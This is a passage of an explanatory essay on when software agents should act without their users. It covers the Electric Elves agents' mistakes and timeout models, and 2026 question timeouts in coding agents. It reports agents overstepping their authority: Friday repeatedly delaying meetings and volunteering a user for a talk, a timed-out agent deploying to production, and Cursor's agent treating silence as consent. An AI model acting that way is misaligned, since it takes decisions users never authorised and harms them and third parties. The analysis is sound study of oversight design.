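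One Friday agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. Scerri and colleagues say that the agent was correctly applying a learned rule, and they do not mention a timeout. Each delay probably left Friday in much the same situation, with its user still absent and the meeting about to start, so it applied the rule and delayed again. The user might have approved any one of these delays, but Friday neglected the other participants, who had to keep rearranging their time. More training examples of the same kind would only have strengthened the rule. Friday needed to look ahead and consider a single longer delay, which would have disrupted people once.

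**The unwanted presentation.** Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Chalupsky and colleagues add that it asked him first, but the timeout then made it follow a rule it had over-generalised from a few examples. The timeout was particularly hard to justify here because doing nothing would have done very little harm, while volunteering Tambe committed him to preparing a talk. Chalupsky and colleagues list eight speaker auctions held under the redesigned system. Assuming all nine users could bid in each, 17 of the 72 possible bids had not arrived when the system announced a winner, yet the group found a speaker every time. If Friday had made no offer, Tambe would have been out of consideration for a while, and Friday could have asked him again the next day.

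Doing nothing was harmful when people were waiting in a meeting room, but almost harmless at the start of an auction. In both cases, the first version's default was to do whatever the choice tree predicted.

### How a relevant fact drops out of a rule

Two of the failures involved over-generalisation. The following toy example shows how this can happen even when a user's choices are sensible and consistent. The data are invented and do not reconstruct the rule that cancelled Tambe's meeting, which the researchers did not publish.

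Suppose an agent has seen eight occasions on which its user was running late for a meeting.

| User's location | Attendees | Director attends | Number of cases | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off site | 2 | No | 2 | Cancel |
| Off site | 5 | No | 2 | Cancel |
| In the building | 2 | No | 2 | Delay 15 minutes |
| In the building | 5 | No | 2 | Delay 15 minutes |

C4.5 measures how mixed a group of choices is by its entropy,

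$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of cases with choice $i$. Four cancellations and four delays have an entropy of 1 bit, and a group in which every choice is the same has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the resulting groups, weighted by their size.

Splitting by location gives two groups that each contain only one choice, so the gain is 1 bit. Splitting by the number of attendees gives two groups that are each half cancellations and half delays, so the gain is 0. The director was never present, so that attribute puts all eight cases into one group, and the gain is again 0. C4.5 also adjusts the gain so that attributes with many values do not have an unfair advantage, but the adjustment makes no difference here. The result is a tree with a single split:

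**Toy choice tree**

- If the user is off site, cancel the meeting.
- If the user is in the building, delay the meeting by 15 minutes.

The finished tree uses neither the number of attendees nor the presence of the director, and it does not show that the reasons differ. The agent's examples included meetings of both sizes, and the user treated them alike, which is some evidence that size does not matter to this user. None of the examples included the director, so the agent has no evidence about whether the director's presence matters.

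Suppose the user is off site before a meeting with the director. The tree predicts that the user will cancel, and all four off-site examples support this. None of those examples involved the director, so checking how well the rule fits them would not reveal a problem.

A single correction might not change the rule. By default, C4.5 accepts a split only if at least two of the resulting groups contain two or more cases. If the user once chose to delay a meeting with the director while off site, a split on the director's presence would put that case in a group of its own. The algorithm would reject the split and continue to predict a cancellation, even though one of the five examples contradicts it. If the agent did not record who was attending, no number of corrections would teach it the distinction. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* mentions the number of attendees as an attribute, but not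 their identities.

Scerri and colleagues accept that C4.5 might eventually have learned rules that handled costs and special cases, but they think it would have needed a very large amount of training data. Their users could hardly have supplied that much, since some had fewer than 20 monitored meetings in seven months, and few of those would have been with a director. An agent that learns about rare meetings from its mistakes also has to disrupt real meetings to collect examples.

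An agent could instead check whether a new case contains something it has never seen, such as the director's presence, and ask the user about it. This would catch the problem in the toy example, but would not have been enough in the first version of the Electric Elves. If the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday would have gone back to the same tree and cancelled the meeting anyway.

### Acting in a silent user's name

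In their 2008 retrospective, Tambe and colleagues recall that they designed the project to study how software agents coordinate. They had not anticipated problems with privacy, social norms and how much an agent should decide alone. The AI Incident Database lists the case as "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

Social norms matter because colleagues may treat an agent's action as the user's own. If the agent cancels Tambe's meeting with a director, the director may conclude that Tambe had something more important to do. Tambe can restore the calendar entry in a moment, but he may still owe the director an explanation. A user who withdraws an offer to present may also look unreliable, even though the agent made the offer. An estimate of how hard an action is to undo should include these explanations as well as the calendar change.

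The agents also affected how people behaved when nothing had gone wrong. Scerri and colleagues report that some users preferred to arrive a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. These users had learned that the agent might act if they gave it no sign that they were coming. A default action can therefore inconvenience users even when the agent never takes it, because they change their behavior to prevent it.

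Users also felt they had less privacy when their agents tracked them and posted their locations on the web. An agent needs some of this information to judge whether a silent user is likely to reply or turn up. But if Anna's colleagues can also see that she is in her office, they may think she is ignoring them when she is only busy. The agent could keep her location from them and still use it to decide whether to wait for her reply.

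Despite these concerns, Scerri and colleagues say that most users felt comfortable with their agents, and attribute this to the agents never making a catastrophic decision. They are describing the version that replaced the fixed timeout with planned handovers between user and agent.

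## Electric Elves, second version: planned handovers between user and agent

Before asking its user a question, the redesigned Friday agent planned what to do if no reply came. The first version had used the same fallback for every question, but the second compared many plans. The plans differed in how long the user had to answer, whether the agent then made the decision itself, and whether it moved the meeting to allow more time. Scerri and colleagues call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy.

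Each plan is a string of letters. H hands the decision to the human user, A means that the agent decides, and D is a coordination change, such as a delay to the meeting. A number in brackets sets a time limit. H(5)A means "give the user five minutes, then decide", which was the first version's rule, and H alone means "ask and wait indefinitely". With HDHA, the agent asks, delays the meeting if it hears nothing, gives the user more time to answer, and finally decides. A plan ends as soon as the user or the agent decides, so the agent skips the later steps if the user replies at once.

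The time limit lets the agent consult people it could not otherwise rely on. A user who knows the answer but is often out of reach may be a good choice if the agent can take the decision back instead of waiting indefinitely.

### What a plan is worth

The expected utility of a plan depends on four things:

- **Decision quality** is the expected utility of the decision itself, given how likely the decision maker is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.
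- **Response probability** is the chance that the user replies at each moment.
- **Wait cost** covers the losses of the whole team.
- **A coordination change** has a value, which is the time it buys, and a cost to the other participants.

Let $Q_H$ be the quality of the user's decision and $Q_A$ the quality of the agent's. Scerri and colleagues let both change over time, because people can judge better whether they will be late when the meeting is close, but constant values keep the equations short. Let $f(t)$ be the probability density of a reply at time $t$, $S(T)$ the chance that no reply has come by time $T$, and $W(t)$ the wait cost up to time $t$. If the agent decides at once, the expected utility is

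$$EU(A) = Q_A - W(0).$$

If it asks and waits indefinitely, each possible reply time contributes the value of a reply at that time, weighted by its probability:

$$EU(H) = \int_0^\infty f(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt.$$

If it asks, waits until $T$ and then decides, the integral stops at $T$, and a second term covers the cases in which the user is still silent:

$$EU(HA) = \int_0^T f(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + S(T)\,[Q_A - W(T)].$$

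### The best timeout

Suppose Anna is late for a three o'clock meeting, and at three her agent asks whether her colleagues should start without her. Her decision is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 4. She takes 10 minutes to reply on average, and her chance of replying in the next minute is the same however long she has been silent. If her colleagues wait $t$ minutes, the wait cost is $0.02t^2$ points, which is 0.5 after five minutes, 4.5 after 15 and 18 after 30. These numbers are illustrative.

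At ten past three, the agent could decide or wait one more minute. The chance that Anna replies in that minute is about 9.5%, and a reply would improve the decision by 6 points, so waiting gains about 0.57 points on average. The penalty for waiting rises by 0.42 points, from 2 to 2.42, so the agent should wait. At twenty past three, another minute still gains about 0.57 points but adds 0.82 to the penalty, so the agent should already have decided.

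The general rule comes from differentiating $EU(HA)$ with respect to the timeout:

$$\frac{d\,EU(HA)}{dT} = f(T)(Q_H - Q_A) - S(T)\,W'(T).$$

Setting this to zero and dividing by $S(T)$ gives

$$r(T)\,(Q_H - Q_A) = W'(T), \qquad r(T) = \frac{f(T)}{S(T)}.$$

$r(T)$ is the user's current rate of replying, given that she has not yet replied. The agent should wait until $r(T)$ times the quality gap between user and agent equals the rate at which the wait cost grows. The wait cost already built up does not appear in the condition, because the agent cannot recover it by deciding now.

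In the example, $0.1 \times 6 = 0.04T$, so the best timeout is 15 minutes. The plan H(15)A is worth about 6.9 points, compared with 6 for waiting forever and 4 for acting at once. If the agent's own decision is worth −20, perhaps because it might wrongly cancel an important meeting, the gap is 30 points and the best timeout is 75 minutes.

| Plan | Value if the agent's decision is worth 4 | Value if the agent's decision is worth −20 |
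|---|---|---|
| Decide at once, A | 4.0 | −20.0 |
| H(5)A | 6.0 | −8.6 |
| H(15)A | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| H(75)A | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Wait indefinitely, H | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A five-minute timeout is reasonable when the agent's decision is worth 4, though no better than waiting forever. When the agent's decision is worth −20, the same timeout loses 8.6 points on average. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their first version: H(5)A does well when the agent decides about as well as the user, and very badly when the user's decision is about ten times as good. The 75-minute timeout would almost never run out, since Anna would stay silent that long only about once in 1,800 cases.

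The best timeout also depends on how quickly the user replies. Scerri and colleagues estimated that their users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog at their workstation and an hour on a Palm Pilot. With the same costs and an agent's decision worth 4, the best timeout is 30 minutes for a user at a workstation and two and a half minutes for a user with a Palm Pilot. The timeout is shorter for the slower user because each minute of waiting is less likely to produce a reply but takes up just as much of the user's colleagues' time.

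Some problems have no useful timeout between zero and infinity. If the reply rate is constant and the wait cost grows linearly, neither side of the condition changes over time. At a wait cost of 0.5 points a minute, waiting is always worthwhile, so the agent should wait indefinitely. At 0.7 points a minute, waiting is never worthwhile, so the agent should decide at once. If the two sides are equal, every timeout is equally good. Scerri and colleagues state part of this result: if the reply rate is constant and the wait cost does not accelerate, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the user, even if the total wait cost could become large.

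A finite timeout therefore needs a reason, such as a wait cost that accelerates or a user who becomes less likely to reply. The shape of the acceleration matters too. In their own worked case, Scerri and colleagues use an exponential wait cost, $\omega e^{\omega t}$. With a constant reply rate $r$, the condition then gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\omega}\ln\frac{r(Q_H - Q_A)}{\omega^2}$$

whenever this is above zero. If $\omega$ is 0.1 per minute, doubling the quality gap adds about seven minutes to the timeout, whatever the timeout was before. With Anna's quadratic cost, doubling the gap doubles the timeout. Two designers who agree about how bad the agent's mistakes are could still choose very different timeouts if one thinks that colleagues' annoyance grows exponentially.

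### Buying time with a delay

At three o'clock, Anna's agent could also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes. In the model, a coordination change moves the clock back, so the wait cost starts at quarter past three and then grows as before. If the agent's decision is worth 4, this raises the value of the best plan from 6.9 to 9.3 points, before subtracting the penalty for delaying the other participants. The delay is worthwhile if that penalty is below 2.4 points. If the agent's decision is worth −20, the limit rises to 3.1 points, because the agent has more to gain from Anna's answer.

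Scerri and colleagues found that a coordination change helps most when the user is neither very likely nor very unlikely to reply soon. This holds for Anna. With an agent's decision worth 4, a 15-minute delay gains 0.9 points if her mean reply time is five minutes, 2.4 if it is ten minutes and 1.3 if it is an hour. The delay gains less with a quick user, who will probably answer before the wait does much harm, and with a very slow one, who probably won't answer in the extra time either.

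If Anna is still silent at quarter past three, a second delay offers the same benefit as the first, and so does a third. If the agent loses one point for each delay, it will keep delaying for as long as she is silent, much as one Friday did in the first version. The second version therefore penalizes each further delay more than the one before, because it annoys the other participants more. This gives the agent a reason to choose one long delay over several short ones. Scerri and colleagues prove that for any number of delays, some combination of penalties, reply probabilities and decision qualities makes that number the best choice, so no fixed number is right in every case.

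### How the agent chose its plan

The equations assume that the user's situation stays the same, but a user may leave the office, start walking to the meeting or switch to a mobile phone. The second version handled such changes with a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model for planning under uncertainty. An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty at each step.

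For a meeting, the state included the user's location, the time relative to the meeting, the meeting's status, who controlled the decision and whether the user had replied. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states, mainly because the researchers divided time finely. The agent could ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend. If it asked, the probability that the next state included a reply came from the user's reply times. Other probabilities described how the user might move between places.

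The rewards expressed the four elements of the model as numbers. The agent gained points when the user replied, when the meeting took place and when the user attended it. It lost points for keeping people waiting and for moving the meeting. The penalty for moving it depended on the number of participants, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting was due. A fourth delay carried an infinite penalty, so the agent could delay a meeting at most three times. Contacting the user also carried a penalty, which was higher for a message to a mobile phone than for a dialog on the workstation.

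A procedure called value iteration then found the best action for every state. It starts with the immediate reward in each state and repeatedly adds the expected value of the states that could come next, until the values stop changing. The result is a policy, a table that gives one action for each state. One such policy produced the sequence HD, in which the agent asked the user, waited, and then delayed the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority if the user had still not answered.

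The agent could switch from HD partway through, because a change in the user's location put it in a different state, where the policy might recommend something else. A single timeout could not account for a user who left the workstation during the wait. Such a user becomes much slower to reply, and the agent should stop expecting an answer within minutes.

Scerri and colleagues compared the equations with the plans that the MDP followed when the user stayed in one place. They used exponential wait costs.

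| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Plan followed by the MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
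| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large ones. Waiting forever is the worst choice in every row, but the size of the negative values means little. The penalty for waiting grows exponentially, and in some cases much faster than the chance of a reply, which produces unrealistic values for a late start, such as minus 200 quadrillion points. The comparison between asking and deciding at once is more informative. Asking first is worth almost three times as much as deciding at once when the user is in the office before a small meeting, but it adds nothing when the user is away before a large one.

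Scerri and colleagues report that the equations closely match the MDP if the delays at the start of its plans are ignored. That is a large exception, because in four of the six cases the agent delayed the meeting twice before it asked its user anything, and these delays were the most noticeable part of the plan for the other participants. The researchers explain that the delays gave the agent time to reduce uncertainty, which the simpler equations do not capture.

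### Seven months with the new version

Over the seven months of daily use, most users had about half of their meetings delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. For most users, the agent made at least half of these delays without being told to. Group members sent each other very few emails about meetings starting late, because the agents announced the delays for them.

According to Scerri and colleagues, the strongest evidence for the redesign is that the agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. The redesign penalised wrong cancellations heavily, so an agent would ask before it cancelled. If its judgement was poor, it could delay the meeting to give the user more time. The remaining errors were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

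This is encouraging, but the researchers did not run the two versions side by side, and they note that users' feedback was too subjective to establish whether the decisions were the best possible. There were also too few meetings to rule out rare serious mistakes. Even if all of the nearly 700 monitored meetings passed without one, and each was an independent test, a true rate of about one serious mistake in 230 meetings would still be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

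In auctions for speaking slots at research meetings, an agent had to decide when to stop waiting for offers and assign the talk, or leave the choice to the human team leader. Of seven auctions that Scerri and colleagues list, the agent settled five and a person settled two, both in unusual circumstances such as a first visit by an outside speaker. The drawbacks of rescheduling a meeting outweighed any benefit, so the agent had no coordination change to consider.

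The costs and the pattern of offers varied little between auctions, and the model predicts that one fixed plan is enough in such a case. The researchers therefore replaced the auction's MDP with three lines of code that carried out HA, and tested them on the logs of three past auctions. The MDP had closed these auctions with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time remaining, and the three lines would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23%. The largest difference is about six hours in a four-day auction. An elaborate planner is therefore unnecessary where the situation hardly changes. By the same reasoning, the first version's learned rules might have worked in a more uniform setting.

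Scerri and colleagues also tested the idea outside the office, on randomly generated problems with 3 to 25 possible decision makers. One of them was always an agent that could answer instantly but less well than the others. In 70% of cases, the best plan contained more than one transfer of control. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the best decision maker and leave it there. When it grew fast, the agent usually gave that person a brief opportunity to decide, then decided itself. Long plans with several handovers and delays were most useful at rates in between. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) later applied transfer-of-control strategies to many uncrewed aircraft and a few people.

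Scerri and colleagues made a further check using an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, which had tested four ways of controlling robots remotely while the operator neglected them to varying degrees. The more a robot could do alone, the less its performance suffered from neglect. Scerri and colleagues translated the four control methods into strategies and obtained curves with the same general shape as those from the experiment. They already knew the result when they chose how to represent each method, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

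### When the agent asked most often

The researchers then varied the rewards one at a time and counted the states in which the resulting policy was to ask, delay the meeting or announce whether the user would attend. These counts don't show how often the agent would ask in practice, because some states are much more common than others.

As the penalty for a coordination change rose, the agent asked the user in more states at first, then in fewer. It was therefore least autonomous when the penalty was moderate. When the penalty was low, the agent could delay the meeting on its own, because a mistake would do little harm. When it was very high, the agent could confidently decide not to delay, and it more often announced that the user would not attend. At a moderate penalty, neither choice was clearly better, so the user's answer was worth the trouble of asking.

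The same rise and fall appeared, for a different reason, when the researchers varied the penalty for keeping people waiting in the meeting room. When the penalty was low, the agent's mistakes did little harm, so it decided alone. When the penalty was very high, the agent could not risk a slow reply, so it again decided alone, even though its decisions were then poor. Raising the stakes therefore does not always make an agent consult people more, because higher stakes can increase the harm done by waiting for an answer as well as the value of a good one.

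Two further experiments varied how long users took to reply and the value of holding the meeting without the user. The agent asked in fewer states as replies became slower or the penalty for asking grew, and it stopped asking altogether when replies were slow enough. For a given penalty, the number of states in which it asked stayed fairly level over a wide range of reply times and then fell sharply. The policy was most unstable when the researchers varied the value of a meeting without the user.

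The settings used in the Electric Elves lay in stable regions, where small errors in the numbers made little difference. Scerri and colleagues warn that this may not be true elsewhere.

### Rules that users could impose

Users sometimes knew better than the designers when an agent should leave a decision to them, but they could hardly express this as probabilities and rewards. The second version therefore let them add safety constraints, which took priority over expected utility. A user could forbid or require a particular state or action.

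Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, which ruled out any delay that would put a meeting at noon. Users could also forbid the agent to do anything but ask when, for example, they were in their own office at the time of a meeting and knew they would make the decision themselves.

A constraint can affect situations other than the one the user had in mind. If every action in a state is forbidden, the agent must avoid that state and any earlier action that might lead to it, even with a small probability. The planning procedure first rules out plans that might break a prohibition, then favors those that meet more requirements, and only then maximizes expected utility. If a prohibition conflicts with a requirement, the prohibition takes precedence, and the agent can tell the user about the conflict.

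Scerri and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the probability of breaking a prohibition at zero whenever some plan can do so. This guarantee depends on the MDP being right about which states can follow which. If the agent wrongly believes that its user is at home, it will not apply a rule about what to do when the user is in the office.

The researchers collected ten different constraints across all the users. Together, these ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the meeting problem and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from about 3.3 to 2.5. Planning took 28% less time, and 53% less in the largest version they tried, because the agent had fewer possibilities to compare. No single user was able or willing to supply ten constraints, so the agent still had to make most of its choices by expected utility.

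The equations do not represent permission. In them, a user's decision differs from the agent's only in quality and timing. If the agent decides almost as well as the user, the best plan is therefore to act without asking, even if the user has not given it the authority. The constraints also let the user withhold that authority, however well the agent would decide.

However, if the user forbids every action except asking and then does not reply, the agent could again wait indefinitely, because it has to keep the question open until the constraint no longer applies. A more useful rule would forbid only harmful actions, such as cancelling the meeting, and let the agent delay the meeting or tell the other attendees that it has no answer.

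### Uncertain reply rates and fallible users

The best timeout depends on how fast the user replies, and an agent may estimate this wrongly. Suppose Anna's agent believes that she takes 10 minutes on average, but she is away from her desk and takes an hour. If the agent's own decision is worth 4 points, it will wait up to 15 minutes instead of two and a half. The plan is then worth 1.5 points, less than deciding at once.

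Even a correct average reply time can mislead if it combines users who are slow with users who never saw the question. Scerri and colleagues assume that a user who has been silent for some time is as likely to reply in the next minute as before, which they consider a reasonable approximation for people who move around. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that Anna missed the message and will not reply, and that otherwise her mean reply time is 10 minutes. Each silent minute makes it more likely that she missed it. The best timeout is then about five and a half minutes instead of 15, because by that point the chance that she saw the message has fallen to about 37% and the expected benefit of waiting another minute no longer exceeds the wait cost. A falling reply rate can also produce a finite timeout when the wait cost grows linearly, so the "zero or never" result no longer holds.

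If the agent's decision is worth −20, the same calculation would have it act after about 14 minutes. Acting then is a mistake if the harm from waiting has a limit. Suppose the meeting ends after half an hour, the harm from waiting stops growing at 18 points, and an unmade decision is worth zero. If Anna never replies, an agent that does nothing loses 18 points, while one that acts after 14 minutes loses about 24. The agent needs to compare its decision with letting the deadline pass, which may do the least harm.

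The MDP also assumes that a user who replies is right. If the user asks for a 15-minute delay, the agent expects the user to arrive within 15 minutes, which is optimistic if the user is stuck in traffic. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) reports that human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse in simulated disaster response. It concludes that agents can neither blindly accept nor blindly reject such advice, and that earlier work on transfers of control had not dealt with this problem when time is critical. In Anna's case, if her answer is worth 7 points instead of 10 because she tends to underestimate her travel time, the best timeout falls from 15 minutes to 7.5.

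### Whose costs count

The equations subtract the colleagues' lost time from the value of the user's decision, so the researchers had to choose how much weight to give each. If they had given twice as much weight to the time of people in the meeting room, Anna's best timeout would have been half as long. In the experiments, small changes to the chosen weights had little effect on the agent's policy, but this does not show that the weights were right.

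Whose interests the agent counts can have a larger effect. Each Friday maximised the expected utility of the whole team. Suppose that Anna bears only a tenth of the wait cost, perhaps as embarrassment when she arrives, and her colleagues bear the rest. An agent that counts only her share should wait 150 minutes before it decides, instead of 15. This is reasonable for Anna, because the extra delay does her little harm and her own answer is better than the agent's, but nearly all of the harm falls on her colleagues.

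It made sense for the Electric Elves to give full weight to third parties' inconvenience because the users belonged to one research group and met the same people every week, so someone whose agent delayed a meeting on Monday might be the one kept waiting on Thursday. A client outside the group has no such arrangement with Anna. Her agent may give up some of her interests without her agreement if it counts the client's time as equal to hers, but if it ignores the client's time, it will delay the client whenever that helps her even slightly.

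The model also ignores the decisions of other agents. Scerri and colleagues leave this problem to future work, and give the example of an agent that could avoid disturbing its user because another participant's agent is about to delay the meeting anyway. Ignoring other agents can also lead to too many delays. If three people are late and each agent counts only the delay it requests, the remaining participants may face three delays, although each agent judged a single delay acceptable.

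## Claude Code, Cursor and Codex: questions that timed out in 2026

In 2026, users of three coding agents found that a question could expire before they answered it. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the code editor Cursor, all of which read and change program files and run commands. Their timers resembled the five-minute timeout in the first version of the Electric Elves, although Claude Code's allowed only one minute.

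A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it. When the model needs an answer, it writes a question with a few options, and the program shows them to the user in a dialog. The model then stops until the program returns some text, which is the model's only evidence of what the user did. The program returns the option the user chose, such as "staging", or, if the user does not respond, whatever text its developers wrote for that case.

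### Sixty seconds in Claude Code

Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of Claude Code on 1 July 2026. The details of its timer come from Olaf Alders, a developer who compared the program's code across versions and published the results on 17 July. An opinion piece, nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), summarises his findings and recommends no-code platforms as the remedy.

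If nobody answered a question within 60 seconds, the program returned a message that the user might be away from the keyboard. It then instructed the model: "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far."

For the first 40 seconds, the dialog looked the same as one that would wait forever, and a countdown appeared only in the last 20. A user who checks four agents in turn, spending half a minute on each, is away from each agent for 90 seconds at a time, so a question could appear and expire before the user saw it.

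The timer also ran on half-finished dialogs. If a user answered some of the questions and then stepped away, the program submitted those answers and the model guessed the rest. The user might later remember answering the dialog and not realise that the model had guessed some of the answers.

One minute is short even for a user who is present. According to Anthropic, a dialog in Claude Code can hold up to four questions with up to four options each, so a full dialog leaves 15 seconds per question. A blogger complained in *make claude code wait for your answer again* that choosing lunch had taken them longer than a minute. The Electric Elves' users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog at their workstations. If programmers also average five minutes, and those who haven't yet answered are equally likely to do so in each minute, about 18% of answers would arrive within 60 seconds, 63%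 within five minutes and 86% within ten.

The timer did not apply to permission requests or plan approvals. The claim in nocode.tech's headline that Claude Code "auto-approved actions" is therefore misleading for users who still approved each command, though more accurate for users who had approved commands in advance.

### The missing changelog entry

Anthropic's official release notes, *v2.1.198*, list more than 30 changes, some as small as the wording of keyboard hints, but not the timer. *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), from the outside release-tracking site Tech Dev Notes, does list new controls for "AFK detection", meaning detection of a user who is away from the keyboard.

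On 2 July, a user named Aleksey Nogin reported the behavior on Claude Code's GitHub page. Within an hour, another user had posted the name of an environment variable that controlled the timer. Anthropic had not documented the variable, and the release notes for version 2.1.199, which came out while the report was open, did not mention the timer. According to nocode.tech, the report attracted 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. These figures show that many people objected, but they don't measure how often the timer led to damage or wasted work.

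Anthropic reversed the default on 3 July. According to the notes for version 2.1.200, Claude Code no longer continues by default when a question goes unanswered, but users can turn on an idle timeout in the settings menu.

Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who maintains the question tool, later explained the change on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Users had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, so he added the timer to help. Feedback inside Anthropic had been good. He apologised and said the feature should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog from the start. Several people replied that the release process mattered more than who had written the change, because a routine check could have caught the missing changelog entry.

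The good feedback from inside Anthropic is weak evidence of how well the timer works for other users. One person who replied to Thariq pointed out that people outside Anthropic are unlikely to be as well equipped for long unsupervised jobs. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports that the Claude Code team releases features to Anthropic's employees first and keeps those that employees go on using. If the timer went through this process, the process would have favored it. People can go on using a feature that saves most of them a little time and occasionally causes a serious mistake, especially if they don't notice when it acts.

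Disclosure matters more for a timer than for most new features because a timer changes what happens when the user does nothing. On 30 June, a user could leave a question on the screen overnight and find it there in the morning. A day later, doing the same would have handed the decision to the model, and these users had no reason to expect that.

### Why a question worked as a safeguard

Thariq said he had not really intended the question tool as a safety gate, but that it had become one for some users. This happened because Claude Code lets users approve commands in advance, either by adding them to a list of permitted actions or by starting the program with an option that skips all permission requests.

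Suppose a user has approved the command that deploys software, because the agent runs it many times a day on a test server called staging. The same command can deploy to production, the server that customers use. During a task, the agent is unsure which one the user means:

1. The model asks, "Staging or production?"
2. The user is away, and the timer runs out.
3. The model judges from the context that the user probably means production.
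4. It runs the deployment command with production as the target.
5. The program finds the command on the approved list and runs it without asking.

The exemption for permission requests does not help here, because step 5 never produces one. The question in step 1 was the user's last chance to intervene. It was about a detail, but the answer determines whether the agent changes something that customers depend on.

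Users arguably should not have relied on this. The model decides whether to ask, and it may deploy without asking if it is confident that the user means production. A permission rule applies every time, however confident the model is. A user who wanted protection could have approved the command for staging only.

However, rules about commands can't cover every dangerous choice. A user may approve a script that sends invoices without being able to list in advance every customer who should not receive one. A question from an uncertain model is an unreliable safeguard, but it catches some of these mistakes. The timer removed that safeguard before users had a chance to write stricter rules.

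Clarifying questions may have become more important since then. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and the user sees fewer permission requests, so more of the user's influence over a task comes through the questions the model chooses to ask. One user who replied to Thariq reported that the classifier had approved some questionable actions and refused some that were obviously fine.

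### What the current timer submits

Since version 2.1.200, Claude Code waits indefinitely for an answer unless the user chooses a limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. It reads this choice only from the user's own settings file, so neither a downloaded project nor a team's shared project files can set a limit. According to nocode.tech, the old environment variables still overrode the menu setting as of July, so a user who had copied one from the GitHub thread might have a timer they had forgotten about.

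In version 2.1.198, the timeout message left the decision to the model. Published descriptions differ on what happens when the newer timer runs out. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, cites Anthropic's settings documentation and says the timer adopts the option that is "pre-selected" in the dialog at that point. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) states more specifically that the program submits whatever the user has selected, or nothing if the user has selected nothing, and not the option marked as recommended. Both articles come from the same Japanese company, which resells Anthropic's products, so they are not independent sources. Anthropic's release note mentions an idle timeout but does not describe what it submits.

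The accounts are compatible if "pre-selected" means "selected by the user before time ran out". The program would then pass on any selection the user had made and let the model decide if there was none, much as the original timer did with partial answers. This is the most likely reading, but it is an inference from secondary descriptions.

The difference would matter to a user who selects "production" to see what it involves and then leaves to take a phone call. Under the rule Classmethod describes, the timer would submit "production" as the answer. Some users who replied to Thariq also reported that a click meant only to bring the terminal window to the front had selected an option or approved a request. A timer that submits the current selection could submit an accidental one as the user's answer.

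Anthropic adjusted the tool again in November. According to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026), when another program runs a session, Claude Code now rejects that program's response to a question if the response sets an undocumented timeout field. This presumably prevents the program from adding a timer that Anthropic does not support.

### Cursor: a timeout reported as a skipped question

Cursor's agent also asks questions in a dialog, and users of its forum complained that the questions expired too soon. In the thread *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, one user reported that the model received the same text when a question timed out as when someone deliberately skipped it. The model then treated the silence as agreement to its defaults. The user still saw this in version 3.7.19 and described it as a safety issue, because the agent went ahead on important questions without input.

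Another participant believed that Cursor had added the limit to stop background agents from getting stuck, and objected that people who did not use background agents could not turn the limit off. These users' accounts do not establish how often the problem occurred.

Unlike a timeout, a deliberate skip shows that the user saw the question, and often that any reasonable option will do. Suppose that 90% of people who skip would accept the model's default, but only 60% of people whose questions time out would. If 20 of every 100 "skipped" messages are real skips and 80 are timeouts, the default suits 66 users out of 100. A model that treats every message as a real skip would estimate 90. These figures are illustrative, but the model will overestimate how many users the default suits whenever people who skip are happier with it than people who are absent.

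The model could not fix this in an individual case by reasoning more carefully. The program could distinguish a button press from a timeout, but it discarded that information before the model received the result. The forum user proposed a separate message for timeouts, so that the agent could stop and wait instead of guessing.

Cursor's staff later told users that a new build contained a fix. In the thread *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user tested version 3.7.40 by leaving three questions open, and reported that all three timed out. The user left one with the cursor in the ordinary message box and no option selected, another with a few words typed into the "Other" field but not sent, and the last with an answer selected but "Continue" not pressed.

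The second test imitated an earlier problem, in which the timeout cleared an answer while the user was still typing it. If only a finished answer stops the timer, the program responds to someone who is still typing as if they were absent. LookOut waited longer if its microphone picked up a "hmmm", and a half-typed sentence is stronger evidence that the user is there and thinking. At the least, a program can restart its timer whenever the user types or changes a selection.

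### Codex: a timer that the model sets

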